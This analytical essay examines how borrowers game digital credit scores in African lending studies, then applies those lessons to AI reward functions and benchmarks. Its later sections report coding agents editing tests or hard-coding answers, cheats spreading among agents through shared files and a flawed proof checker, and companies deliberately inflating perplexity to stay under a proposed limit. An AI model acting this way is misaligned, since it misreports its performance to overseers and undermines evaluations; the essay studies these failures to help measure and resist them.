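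There is a little evidence on how many borrowers game their scores by taking loans and repaying them the same day. Blackmon and colleagues found that 4 percent of borrowers in the lenders' records had fully repaid within 24 hours. This group would include people who borrow only to build a record with as little risk as possible, along with market traders who restock in the morning and repay at night. Most of these quick repayers used a single lender, so they probably weren't repaying with money borrowed from another. The figure suggests that only a minority borrowed for a day just to build a record, though it leaves out borrowers who hold an unneeded loan for a week before returning it.

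The Kenyan records show that many small loans go unpaid and that a substantial minority of borrowers have struggled with debt. They don't show proxy collapse, and the much lower share of bad loans among larger loans is mild evidence against complete collapse. A partial decline could easily have happened without showing up in these records. Some scores may also have been poor from the start, like the Nairobi startup's first model.

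A lender could use records it already keeps to check whether borrowers are gaming its score. For each loan, it would need the score, the model version and input data that produced it, the customer's previous loans, and whether the customer had repaid by a fixed date. It could then compare customers whose account activity jumped just before they applied with customers who had the same score but whose accounts had always been busy. If the first group defaulted more often, and the gap had widened since borrowers learned that activity affects the score, gaming would be the likely cause.

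The other explanations need different tests. If the reporting floor matters, loans of KSh 900 should default noticeably more often than loans of KSh 1,100 to similar people, and the gap should have begun in 2020. If inexperience matters, first-time borrowers should default more than established customers who take the same small amount. To detect a trader who repays one lender with money borrowed from another, a lender would need up-to-date records of her loans from its competitors. The daily reporting to credit bureaus that Blackmon and colleagues proposed could supply these records.

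## Whether loans that score well are good for borrowers

Even complete repayment records wouldn't show whether loans helped borrowers, because a borrower who skips meals to repay is recorded as a success. Comparing borrowers with everyone else doesn't show this either, because lenders choose people who were likely to do well anyway, while people often apply because something has gone wrong. Researchers need to compare two similar groups of people, only one of which could borrow.

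A strict score cutoff lets researchers compare similar people who did and did not qualify for a loan. M-Shwari scores each new customer and at first lends only to those above a cutoff. Bharadwaj, Jack and Suri (2019), in *Fintech and Household Resilience to Shocks*, compared customers just above the cutoff with those just below it. Brailovskaya, Dupas and Robinson (2023), in *Is Digital Credit Filling a Hole or Digging a Hole?*, did the same in Malawi with Kutchova, a tiny loan from the phone company Airtel and a partner bank.

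Lenders can also approve people at random. For *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues (2022) had a Nigerian lender approve half of the applicants in a trial regardless of their scores. In Kenya, a lender that Zawya identifies as Tala had been testing its scoring model by approving a few randomly chosen applicants it would normally have rejected. *Digital Lending and Financial Well-Being* (Chen, Even-Tov and colleagues, 2024) compares some of these approved applicants with similar people the lender had turned down.

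| Study | Who could borrow | People studied | Follow-up | Main effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bharadwaj and colleagues, Kenya | Those just above a cutoff | 4,136 | At least 18 months | Share going without something after a shock fell 6.3 points from 68%; no clear effect on savings or assets |
| Brailovskaya and colleagues, Malawi | Those just above a cutoff | About 4,000 | 3 to 9 months | Share satisfied with their finances rose 12 points from 55%; no clear effect on financial security |
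| Björkegren and colleagues, Nigeria | A random half, whatever their score | 1,618 | About 3 months | Well-being rose 0.281 standard deviations; no significant effect on income, spending or resilience |
| Chen and colleagues, Kenya | Randomly chosen rejected applicants | 5,023 borrowers, 4,352 others | 158 days on average | Reported income rose 20.8%; M-Pesa balances rose 8.2% |

None of the four studies found that access to loans made people worse off on average. The M-Shwari result has the longest follow-up. About 90 percent of the households had recently suffered a shock such as an illness or a lost job, and those that qualified for loans were 6.3 percentage points less likely to cut back because of it. That estimate is imprecise, with a range from under 1 point to about 12. It is also an average over everyone who qualified, but qualifying raised the share who ever took an M-Shwari loan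 by only 24 points. If the whole effect came through these extra borrowers, it would be about 26 points among them. Savings and assets hardly changed, which isn't surprising because the loans averaged only about $5.

In the Nigerian trial, well-being improved among people whose scores would normally have ruled them out. The gain was enough to move a typical person from the middle of the group to about the 61st percentile, and it came mainly from fewer symptoms of depression. Offering larger first loans had no detectable effect. The survey covered only 1,618 of the 46,937 people in the trial, and borrowers still owed 46 percent of the money they had received, which means many of them reported how they felt before they had finished repaying.

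In Malawi, people just above the line borrowed only about $2 more over nine months. A 12-point rise in satisfaction is large for so little extra borrowing, and the other measures of financial well-being showed no significant change, so some of the rise may be due to chance.

### What the missing bunching says about gaming

A cutoff study is only sound if people can't place themselves just above the cutoff. If they could, scores would bunch there, as Colombia's poverty scores did. Bharadwaj and colleagues plotted the scores of 6,000 M-Shwari customers and saw no bunching above the cutoff. They judged this by eye rather than with a formal test, but they also found no jump at the cutoff in customers' age, sex, airtime use or M-Pesa activity. The scores in Malawi were equally smooth around the cutoff of 834.

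The lack of a heap of scores just above the cutoff is good evidence that borrowers couldn't aim for it. It is much weaker evidence that they weren't gaming the score, because M-Shwari never tells customers their scores, so borrowers who raise theirs don't know when they have passed the cutoff. Suppose 100 people naturally have each possible score, and half of the people at each score raise theirs by 5 points. Near the cutoff, there will still be 100 people at each score, made up of 50 who did nothing and 50 who started 5 points lower. The plot would show no heap there, even though half of the scores would be inflated.

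M-Shwari's score reflects the six months before a customer opens an account and never changes afterward, but most of the tactics that borrowers described to MicroSave come later and are meant to raise the loan limit. At least one of them works, because M-Shwari lets customers who start with a limit of zero qualify for loans by saving in their accounts. Nearly 30 percent of the people just below the cutoff had taken a loan within 18 months. The plot of opening scores can't show whether the money they saved was their own. In Malawi, the scores came from mobile-money use in early 2019, when Kutchova wasn't lending, so few people could have had a reason to game them.

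### Well-being measured by phone

Chen and colleagues measured well-being mainly with data from borrowers' phones. Earlier research had found that people who travel more, know more people and move more money tend to be better off. Lenders use similar data to score applicants, so borrowers trying to raise their score might also change the measures meant to show whether the loan helped.

| Measure | Change relative to rejected applicants | How someone could raise it without being better off |
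|---|---|---|
| Amounts of money in incoming texts | +14.9% | Pass other people's money through the account |
| Average M-Pesa balance | +8.2% | Hold a savings group's money |
| Texts sent and received | +26.8% | Text more |
| Phone numbers in contacts | +2.9% | Save more numbers |
| Share of contacts who repaid Tala on time | +5.6% | Add reliable borrowers as contacts |
| Cell towers passed in a month | +63.6% | Travel more, at some cost |
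| Cities visited in a month | +9.4% | Travel more, at some cost |

The researchers mention gaming by borrowers only in passing and didn't test for it. They note in one footnote that the lender doesn't necessarily use these data in its score. In another, they explain that they counted amounts only in incoming texts because people can more easily manipulate the texts they send.

Two things suggest that gaming isn't the main explanation. First, the largest change is in cell towers, which are among the hardest of these measures to fake. Second, gaming would distort the comparison only if approved borrowers did more of it than rejected applicants, who also had a reason to look good because they wanted loans and could reapply after 30 days.

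Chen and colleagues estimated each effect with and without controls that include the lender's own score, and most of the estimates are slightly larger with those controls. This implies that the approved borrowers' scores fell by roughly 9 percent relative to those of the rejected applicants. If the borrowers were trying to raise their scores, they were failing, and the fall also fits poorly with a large improvement in their finances. However, some people may have stopped at their last application because Tala turned it down.

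The loan itself can also change the measures. The researchers left out texts from the lender and any that arrived within a day of an application, but borrowers repay weeks later, and M-Pesa confirms payments by text. Suppose a phone holds 100 messages mentioning an average of KSh 1,346, the mean in the sample. Four texts confirming repayments of KSh 4,226 each, the average loan plus interest, would raise that average by 8 percent. A borrower who gathers money before the due date will also temporarily have a higher balance.

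The income and employment figures come from the loan application form, so they are not an independent check. Someone who has borrowed from Tala four times may have a better idea of what to write on it. The reported gains are also hard to believe. The median income in the sample was about KSh 20,000 a month, so a rise of 20.8 percent is more than KSh 4,000 a month, which exceeds the average loan of KSh 3,675. The share of people with work also rose by 23.5 percentage points relative to the rejected applicants.

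A more serious problem is that the comparison left out different kinds of people from each group. Tala approved people at random, but the main sample includes only those who applied again, and people who default cannot reapply. The researchers also excluded rejected applicants who had since obtained a loan from Tala, and Tala probably approved them because their prospects had improved. Suppose each group has 100 people with equal incomes and the loans have no effect. Incomes then rise by 20 percent for half of each group and fall by 20 percent for the other half. If 20 of the 50 approved borrowers whose incomes fell default and leave the sample, average income among the other 80 is 5 percent higher than at the start. If 20 of the 50 rejected applicants whose incomes rose get loans and are excluded, the average among the other 80 is 5 percent lower. The loans would then appear to have raised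 incomes by about 10 percent.

Chen and colleagues recognized part of this problem and repeated the analysis with data that Tala's app collects every month, whether or not the person reapplies. Over an average of 235 days, balances rose by 4.4 percent and the number of cities visited by 4.6 percent, about half the increases in the first analysis. Amounts in texts rose by 24.1 percent, more than in the first analysis. This check can include defaulters, but only those who keep the app after Tala stops lending to them, and it doesn't cover income or employment. The study makes it fairly likely that many of the people Tala used to reject could use a loan well, but its estimates of how much they gained are probably too high.

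### Four things a lender could optimize

A lender could train its score to predict repayment, profit after fees, repeat borrowing or benefit to the borrower. The table compares two imaginary loans of KSh 1,000, each made to 100 people. Both carry Kutchova's charges of 10 percent for the loan and another 12.5 percent for paying late. Loan A lets traders buy extra stock that earns them KSh 250 each. Every trader who repays does so on time. Loan B spares people some trouble before payday, which is worth KSh 120 to each of them. Thirty repay on time, 60 repay late and 10 never repay.

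| | Loan A | Loan B |
|---|---|---|
| Loans repaid | 96 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Lender's profit per loan, after defaults | KSh 56 | KSh 65 |
| Further loans per borrower in a year | 4 | 8 |
| Average gain for a borrower who repays | KSh 150 | −KSh 63 |

A lender that wants repayment will prefer loan A. One that wants profit or repeat business will prefer loan B, although it has more than twice as many defaults and leaves the average borrower who repays worse off. Here the loan with the better repayment rate is also better for borrowers, but that doesn't have to be the case. If the extra stock earned traders only KSh 20 and they made up the difference from their food money, they would lose KSh 80 each, more than the borrowers in loan B, and the lender's records would look the same.

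Lenders rarely reveal what their scores are trained to predict. The best evidence comes from Malawi, where the scoring firm scored each customer on "predicted profitability". Brailovskaya and colleagues never saw the formula and suspected that it actually predicted repayment. But they noted that customers who paid late were the most profitable, and that the firm would presumably take this into account in future.

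Kutchova's late fees can make borrowers who pay late more profitable than those who pay on time. Borrowers pay 10 percent in fees if they repay on time and 32.5 percent if they repay at least 15 days late. Leaving aside the longer wait for the money, a group that always pays that late and defaults 17 percent of the time is as profitable as one that always repays on time. Airtel's published terms listed the first late fee as 2.5 percent, when it was actually 12.5 percent. About a fifth of the loans that weren't paid on time were repaid in full within a day, apparently because borrowers had the money in their accounts and the system took it, along with the fee, after the deadline. These borrowers gained nothing by paying late, and a score trained on profit would favor people who make the same mistake.

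Other lenders have less to gain from late payment. The Nigerian lender charges no late fee, and Tala charges a single fee of 8 percent and stops adding interest after the due date, so their profits depend more on repayment and repeat business. According to Chen and colleagues, the Kenyan lender approved rejected applicants at random partly to see whether it could lend more at an acceptable level of risk. The Kenyan lender also stopped reporting good repayment to credit bureaus, on the grounds that having a digital loan can count against a borrower at a bank. This may protect customers, but it also keeps rivals from finding out which of them are reliable.

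Tala (2025) says that it measures customers' financial well-being year-round, and that the Kenyan study left it "more confident than ever" in its position. There is no public evidence that Tala uses these measurements to decide who gets a loan. The company had an interest in the study's result, though both Tala and Even-Tov told Zawya that it only supplied anonymized data and had agreed to publication whatever the findings.

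### Slower loans in Mexico

Lenders can also change repayment without changing whom they lend to. In *Too Fast, Too Furious?*, Burlando, Kuhn and Prina studied 11,512 loans from an online lender in Mexico. The lender paid out approved loans in batches, two to four times a day. Borrowers didn't know about the batches, so whether an application just made one or just missed it was largely luck. Missing a batch added almost 10 hours to the wait, roughly doubling it.

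The delay raised the share of loans repaid by 5.6 percentage points, which cut defaults by 21 percent. Burlando and colleagues suggest that a wait may curb impulsive spending or give other household members a say, but they had little data to test either idea. They also had to reconstruct the batches from the payment times and leave out loans submitted in the 20 minutes after each estimated deadline, because those weren't comparable with the rest.

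The same applicant can therefore be a better or worse risk depending on how fast the money arrives, so a score fitted to instant loans partly measures how people handle instant loans. The later abstract of *Too Fast, Too Furious?* (Burlando, Kuhn and Prina, 2023) suggests that selective delays could help both lenders and borrowers. But the lender in the study advertised loans in "minutes", and a lender that slows down may lose customers to a faster rival. Delay could also hurt some borrowers. A parent who needs medicine tonight may still repay a loan that arrives too late to help, and the study would not detect that harm because it recorded repayment and not how people fared.

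### Small average effects and heavy losses

Several findings besides the average effects support the view that critics exaggerate the harm. The random approvals in Kenya and Nigeria went to people the lenders considered bad risks, who should be the easiest to hurt. M-Shwari borrowers near the cutoff paid interest equal to only about 1.2 percent of their consumption over a year. In Nigeria, 94 percent of those surveyed said they didn't regret borrowing from the lender, and in Malawi only 12 percent of borrowers regretted a past loan. The Star (2025) quotes Jung Koo Kang, who co-wrote the Tala study, as saying that borrowers who were expected to misuse credit had seen "significant improvements in financial well-being". On this view, lenders' cutoffs may be too strict.

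Brailovskaya and colleagues also tested whether people borrow because they don't understand the cost. They gave some Kutchova customers a 15-minute phone lesson on fees and the risks of default. The lesson raised the share who borrowed over the next nine months by 1.9 percentage points, from 40.6 percent, and the share who ever defaulted by 1.6 points, from 19.7 percent. Perhaps people had expected the loans to cost more than the lesson said. But the lesson used Airtel's published late fee, which was far below the real one, so the result doesn't show that fully informed customers would still want the loans.

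An average gain can also hide large losses for a minority of borrowers. If 90 of 100 borrowers gain KSh 300 each and the other 10 lose KSh 2,000 each, the average gain is KSh 70, which would probably not be statistically significant in a survey of a few thousand people. Such a minority may exist. In the Nigerian study, 23 percent of borrowers defaulted at least once in about three months, although only 7 percent of loans ended in default. In Malawi, 16 percent of borrowers paid the maximum late penalty at least twice. These borrowers didn't necessarily lose more than they gained, and defaulters at least keep the money, but they are the group to check for serious losses.

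The studies are also least likely to include the people who fared worst. The M-Shwari survey failed to reach 31 percent of its sample. That share was the same on both sides of the cutoff, which helps keep the comparison fair, but we don't know how the people it missed fared. The main Tala sample contains no defaulters.

The results also don't cover harsher lenders, as Even-Tov acknowledged to Zawya. The same article describes Valentine Amondi, a trader in Homa Bay who took a KSh 10,000 loan from a digital lender but received only KSh 6,000 because the lender deducted its charge in advance. The charge for the 30-day loan was 67 percent of the money she received. That is more than four times the rate Tala's randomly approved borrowers paid, so their average gains are weak evidence of how she fared.

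Small loans on moderate terms probably help more people than they hurt, at least for the first year or two. The studies so far can't rule out heavy losses for perhaps one borrower in ten, and there is even less evidence about people who borrow at higher limits for years.

Some evidence also suggests that a score built on repayment turns away people whom a loan would help. In Nigeria, the gains in well-being seemed larger for applicants with low scores and for the unemployed, though the differences weren't statistically significant. Some of the gains in the Tala study were larger for people without a credit bureau score. To rank applicants by benefit, a lender would have to keep approving some at random and then find out how all of them had fared, including those who defaulted and those it turned down.

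## What carries over to reward functions and benchmarks in AI

AI developers also train on what they can measure. In reinforcement learning, a program gives each of a model's attempts at a task a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded behavior more common. The reward may depend on whether code passes a set of tests, or on a second model's prediction of how much a person would like an answer. Developers also compare finished models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, and a benchmark becomes a target once they choose models by their results on it. Developers want working code and truthful answers, and rewards and benchmarks are only proxies for these.

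### Four versions of Goodhart's law

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's 2018 paper *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* describes four ways a proxy can fail: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever proxy and goal are imperfectly correlated. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. The people with the largest savings balances will include some who just had a windfall, so as a group they will repay less reliably than their balances suggest. Likewise, if a developer trains fifty versions of a model and keeps the one with the best benchmark result, that version will do a bit worse on new questions. The remedy is to expect a less extreme result on the goal than on the proxy. If the proxy is the sum of the goal and an independent error, and goal and error are normally distributed with the same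 spread, someone 2 points above average on the proxy is on average 1 point above average on the goal, and choosing the highest scorer is still right.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization moves into a range where the old correlation no longer holds. Prompt repayment of KSh 500 loans may be a poor predictor of how the same people would handle KSh 10,000. A model that learned to judge ordinary answers may give a very high score to one unlike anything in its training data. *Embedded Agency* describes this version as harder to anticipate, because the change can be abrupt.

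In causal Goodhart, the proxy is correlated with the goal, but changing the proxy does not affect the goal. For example, careful people may both save money and repay their loans, even if saving has no effect on repayment. In AI, informative answers tend to be long, so a model trained to predict quality may learn to give longer answers higher scores. Optimizing for those scores then produces longer answers that are no better.

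In adversarial Goodhart, an agent with a different aim manipulates the proxy. The fraudster with 30 SIM cards did this to a lender, and a coding model does something similar when it edits the test file so that its broken program passes. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) notes that Manheim and Garrabrant subdivide this variant by how the regulator and the agent behave.

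The evidence from borrowers bears mostly on the adversarial variant, because it concerns people who respond to a rule for their own reasons. It also bears on the causal variant, which determines whether a response counts as gaming or improvement. The causal question did not arise in the Nairobi experiment, because every response to its rules was gaming. We learn much less from borrowers' tactics about the other two variants, which can occur even when nobody adapts.

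### When optimizing a proxy helps and when it hurts

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models a situation in which people value several things that compete for limited resources, but the reward counts only some of them. In this model, a system that keeps raising its reward eventually takes resources away from everything the reward omits.

Suppose a coding model has 100 units of effort to divide between passing tests and keeping the code secure. The value to the user is the effort spent on one multiplied by the effort spent on the other, but the reward depends only on passing tests. The model starts with 60 units unused.

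| Effort on passing tests | Effort on security | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 400 |
| 80 | 20 | 1,600 |
| 95 | 5 | 475 |
| 99 | 1 | 99 |

The reward keeps rising as the model puts more effort into testing. The user benefits while that effort would otherwise go unused, but loses once more testing means less work on security. A credit score has the same flaw if it counts repayment but not the meals a borrower skips to make the payments.

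Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be unlimited, but only under strong assumptions. The optimization must go on indefinitely, and losing the things the reward omits must be ruinous, no matter how much people get of the things it includes. If users could manage without security, a reward based on tests would do limited harm. They also find that people can do better by basing the reward on everything in the system's surroundings, or by revising it as they see the results.

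Errors can make a proxy fail even when it omits no part of the goal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats the proxy as the goal plus a random error. This effect is very weak when the errors are normally distributed. But if very large errors are more common than very large values of the goal (the error has a heavier "tail"), the proxy and the goal can become negatively correlated among the highest proxy scores.

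Rare bugs can have the same effect as a heavy tail. Suppose the true quality of a model's answers follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A grader measures quality exactly, except that a bug adds a random 100 to 1,000 points to one answer in a thousand. The developer generates a number of answers and keeps the one with the highest grade.

| Answers generated | Chance that at least one triggers the bug | Average true quality of the winner |
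|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.52 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | About 0 |

Generating more answers and keeping the highest-scoring one helps at first. After that, the chosen answer is more likely to exploit the grader's bug than to be good, and the highest-scoring of ten thousand answers is no better than one picked at random. Testing the grader on a few dozen answers would not have revealed the bug.

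The 2024 analysis assumes that the error is unrelated to the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops this assumption and finds that the result is qualitatively the same when both the goal and the error have thin tails. Heavy tails can also defeat the common safeguard of penalizing a model for moving away from its starting behavior. In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso prove that with heavy-tailed errors, a model can earn an enormous reward while staying very close to its starting behavior and becoming no more useful. The penalty works if the errors have thin tails and are independent of the goal. Reassuringly, the reward models they examined seemed to have thin tails.

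In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Joar Skalse and colleagues call a proxy unhackable if raising it can never lower the goal. If a system can choose any random mixture of behaviors, only trivial proxies meet this definition, such as one that ranks everything exactly as the goal does. Practically every useful reward therefore counts as hackable, so the definition doesn't help a developer choose between two of them.

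In *Correlated Proxies*, also from 2024, Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan start from how well proxy and goal correlate in the behavior of an existing model. They call it reward hacking when optimizing such a proxy leaves the goal worse off than it was under that model. If *r* is the correlation, and *D* measures how differently the optimized model behaves (the square root of a quantity called the chi-squared divergence), then

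gain in goal ≥ [gain in proxy − *D*√(1 − *r*²)] / *r*,

with both gains in standard deviations. The part of the proxy that is unrelated to the goal has size √(1 − *r*²), and a change in behavior of size *D* can inflate it by at most *D* times that much. Whatever gain is left over must come from the goal.

Suppose *r* = 0.8 and training raises the proxy by 1 standard deviation. If *D* is 1.2, the goal has risen by at least 0.35. If *D* is 2, the formula gives −0.25, so the goal may have fallen. The best single feature in Björkegren and Grissen's phone data had a correlation with repayment of only 0.16, and with a correlation that low the formula guarantees almost nothing. The formula also assumes that the starting model at least occasionally does everything the optimized model does. A completely new trick makes *D* infinite, so the formula guarantees nothing in the case where a developer would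 most want a guarantee.

### Rewards that rise while quality falls

Checking a reward against people's real opinions throughout training is usually too expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimized a language model against these proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

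The gold score rose, leveled off and then fell, while the proxy score kept improving. When the researchers generated many answers and kept the one the proxy liked best, the gold score followed the curve

*d*(*α* − *βd*).

Here *d* measures how far the chosen answers had moved from the model's usual ones. *α* describes how good the proxy is at first, and *β* describes how fast it gets worse. With *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.1, for example, the gold score peaks at 2.5 when *d* = 5 and falls back to zero at *d* = 10. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, whose formula includes a logarithm. Larger proxy models and more data to train them raised the peak.

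A developer who knew this curve could stop optimizing at its peak. But the gold score also came from a model, so the experiment didn't capture any difference between that model's scores and people's judgments. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that the curves might stop holding once models could.

By 2025, coding models could cheat on the tests used to score them. *EvilGenie* (2025) is a benchmark that makes cheating easy by letting agents write the expected answers into their code or edit the test files. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both cheated in these sorts of ways. A language model asked to judge the code was very good at catching clear cases, and extra tests hidden from the agents added little. Telling a model not to cheat may not help either. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI,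 a research institute that warns of risks from advanced AI, describes one task on which a model cheated 80 percent of the time. The rate was 70 percent when the prompt asked it not to reward hack, and 95 percent when the prompt asked it to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended. The differences may be chance, but neither instruction came close to stopping the cheating.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

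AI agents that can see each other's work can pick up tricks from one another, much as borrowers pass on tips. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade cheating, so an honest agent had to submit code that failed the test or report the test as faulty.

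Agents working alone cheated 7 percent of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a file. The file listed teammates' code from the previous round and marked any code that had passed the tests as accepted. Of the agents that saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Models differed a lot, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

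A third of the agents cheated in the first round, when the file was still empty and they had no earlier cheating to copy. They apparently did so because of one sentence in their instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Without that sentence, only 4 of 68 cheated. Similarly, MicroSave found that borrowers in Kenya had learned many of their tactics from lenders' own marketing.

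A borrower who hears a tip from a friend can't see the friend's score, has to spend money or time to try the tip, and may never learn whether it worked. An agent in Vaid's experiments saw working code together with the verdict on it, and could reuse the idea with almost no effort. That probably explains much of the speed with which ideas spread among the agents. In a Google DeepMind experiment described by the technology site tbreak, 100 agents were working on 71 mathematical conjectures when one found a flaw in the proof checker. Fake proofs of the remaining problems spread through a shared library in 27 minutes, although some agents audited them and complained.

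Refusing to reward a tactic seems to deter agents less than one would expect it to deter people. A trader whose friend tried a trick and was refused a loan would have little reason to copy it. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw them cheated anyway. But those agents had no honest way to pass, whereas a trader can also raise a borrowing limit by repaying on time. Warnings from honest teammates worked better. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents copied a lone cheater when nobody objected. One warning cut that number to 12, and a second cut it to 2.

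How long the habit lasts is unclear. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation. But when a new agent took over with only written notes, most of the difference disappeared, and in networks of 256 agents, no agent cheated on the second problem. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the experiments don't show how often agents cheat this way in ordinary use.

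### A limit based on predicting text

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that developers use perplexity to compare models and set shared safety standards. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that much of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining, when it learns to predict text. To measure how well a model predicts, developers divide text it wasn't trained on into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and record the probability *p* the model gave to each token that came next. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that gave every correct token a 50 percent chance would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

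In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, David Manheim (2026) quotes the central passage of OpenAI's proposal. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.7. Under the proposal, developers would agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and wouldn't cross them until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI behavior.

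Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that perplexity has held up as a measure of progress while many benchmarks became obsolete. But during that time, no company had a reason to make its models look bad at prediction. A limit based on perplexity would give them one, much as Colombia's eligibility line gave officials a reason to make families look poor.

A company can easily make a model score worse than its abilities warrant. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives some real words a probability of zero. An auditor would catch that, but smaller changes would be enough to distort the score. If a company made its model rate one correct token in a hundred about 7.4 times less likely,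 the loss would rise by 0.02, the full width of the range where Pachocki expects new capabilities. If those tokens were unimportant, users might never notice.

Even honest companies can get different losses per token for models that predict text equally well. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 1,000 on the same passage. One divides it into 1,000 tokens and has a loss of 1.0 per token, while the other divides it into 1,250 and has a loss of 0.8. Manheim, who worked on the four variants of Goodhart's law, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a comparison that ignored this would put Anthropic's models closer to any limit. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for the difference isn't hard.

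*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model with a lower loss isn't always more accurate. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions correctly 85 percent of the time but is always 99 percent sure, which gives it a loss of 0.70. A second model that is right 80 percent of the time and always 80 percent sure has a lower loss, 0.50.

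Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own, but objected that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on Anthropic's index of overall capability, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI's curve shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A limit just below GPT-4's loss would therefore have allowed most of the progress between them.

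Kaplan also thinks that companies could inflate their loss with almost no downside, and that a limit on pretraining would push them toward more reinforcement learning, where he sees a greater risk of misaligned behavior. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* offers some evidence of how much progress could shift to reinforcement learning. It estimates that among freely downloadable models with the same perplexity, capability still rose about half as fast as it did among the best freely downloadable models overall. If that holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov isn't sure of, capping perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

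Halving it would still be a large effect, and Larsen and colleagues support a limit despite these objections. They expect outside auditors to notice the worst gaming, and they think companies could amend the standard over time. Manheim considers pretraining perplexity harder to game than most alternatives, though he agrees that a limit on pretraining alone isn't enough. Kaplan would also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. The case for several measures seems strong to me only if they fail in different ways. For example, a company that inflated its loss would still have to hide a capable finished model.

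A model scored by perplexity on a fixed text can't change the text it has to predict, but a system that forecasts real events might change those events. Suppose a bank has a 20 percent chance of a run, but a public forecast of 99 percent would frighten enough depositors to raise the chance to 99 percent. The 20 percent forecast would have an average squared error of 0.16, and the 99 percent forecast an error of 0.01, so a system that chose its forecasts purely for accuracy would forecast 99 percent. Training on old records doesn't directly reward this, because forecasts can't affect past events. The danger arises if a system searches for whichever forecast will score best, or if developers keep the models that turn out most accurate in use. Scoring two forecasters against each other could remove the incentive, because a more predictable world would help both equally, but the known proofs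 assume that both have the same information.

### Where borrowers and models differ

Borrowers have needs unrelated to their credit scores. A trader may save both to raise her credit limit and because her child is often ill, so a lender that discounts her savings may hurt someone who would have repaid. Closing a loophole in an AI system's reward function doesn't usually raise this concern. The findings about whom a stricter rule burdens therefore have no obvious counterpart in AI training, though they still apply to the people a finished system evaluates.

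A lender's score also does little to change a borrower's character, whereas training changes the model itself. Vaid cites research in which models that learned to cheat on some tasks during training went on to cheat on unrelated ones. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. Lenders need this less, because a borrower who stops spacing out calls to raise one lender's score doesn't go on to cheat at everything else.

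Unlike a lender, a developer can also set the penalty for changing behavior. In the one-feature example, a borrower raised a feature by *b*/*c*, the weight divided by the manipulation cost. Suppose a model's behavior has the same single feature, normally distributed with variance 1, and the developer applies a penalty of *λ* per unit of divergence from the starting model. Moving the average by *d* incurs a penalty of *λd*²/2, so training moves it by *b*/*λ*. Here *λ* plays the same role as *c*, but the developer can easily double it, whereas *c* depends on things the lender doesn't control, such as the price of a text message.

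This penalty applies to good changes as well as bad ones, and in Gao and colleagues' experiments it did no better than stopping training early. It also measures distance from old behavior, which may have little to do with how hard a trick is to find. In Nairobi, an estimate of how hard it was to change calls or texts could stay useful for years, because people don't become far better at changing them. But a trick that is too hard for one model may be easy for its successor, or for a weaker model that has seen it in a shared file, so a reward function that passed last year's tests could fail this year even if no one has changed it.

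Most of the harm in the lending models came from some borrowers gaming their scores more than others, because a lender could subtract an increase that everyone shared. In AI, a shared increase can still cause problems. If every company's models gain 10 points by exploiting a flaw in a benchmark, the ranking is still right, but a safety limit based on the absolute score can give the wrong result.

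Despite these differences, the most useful lesson is to measure a proxy while people or models are trying to game it. Björkegren and colleagues paid people to game their rules before judging how well the rules worked. Developers can do this more cheaply, since they can run identical copies of a model and change one sentence. Vaid's results suggest testing agents in teams as well as alone. The US standards agency NIST similarly advises that scores in AI evaluations must capture what the evaluator intends and resist gaming.

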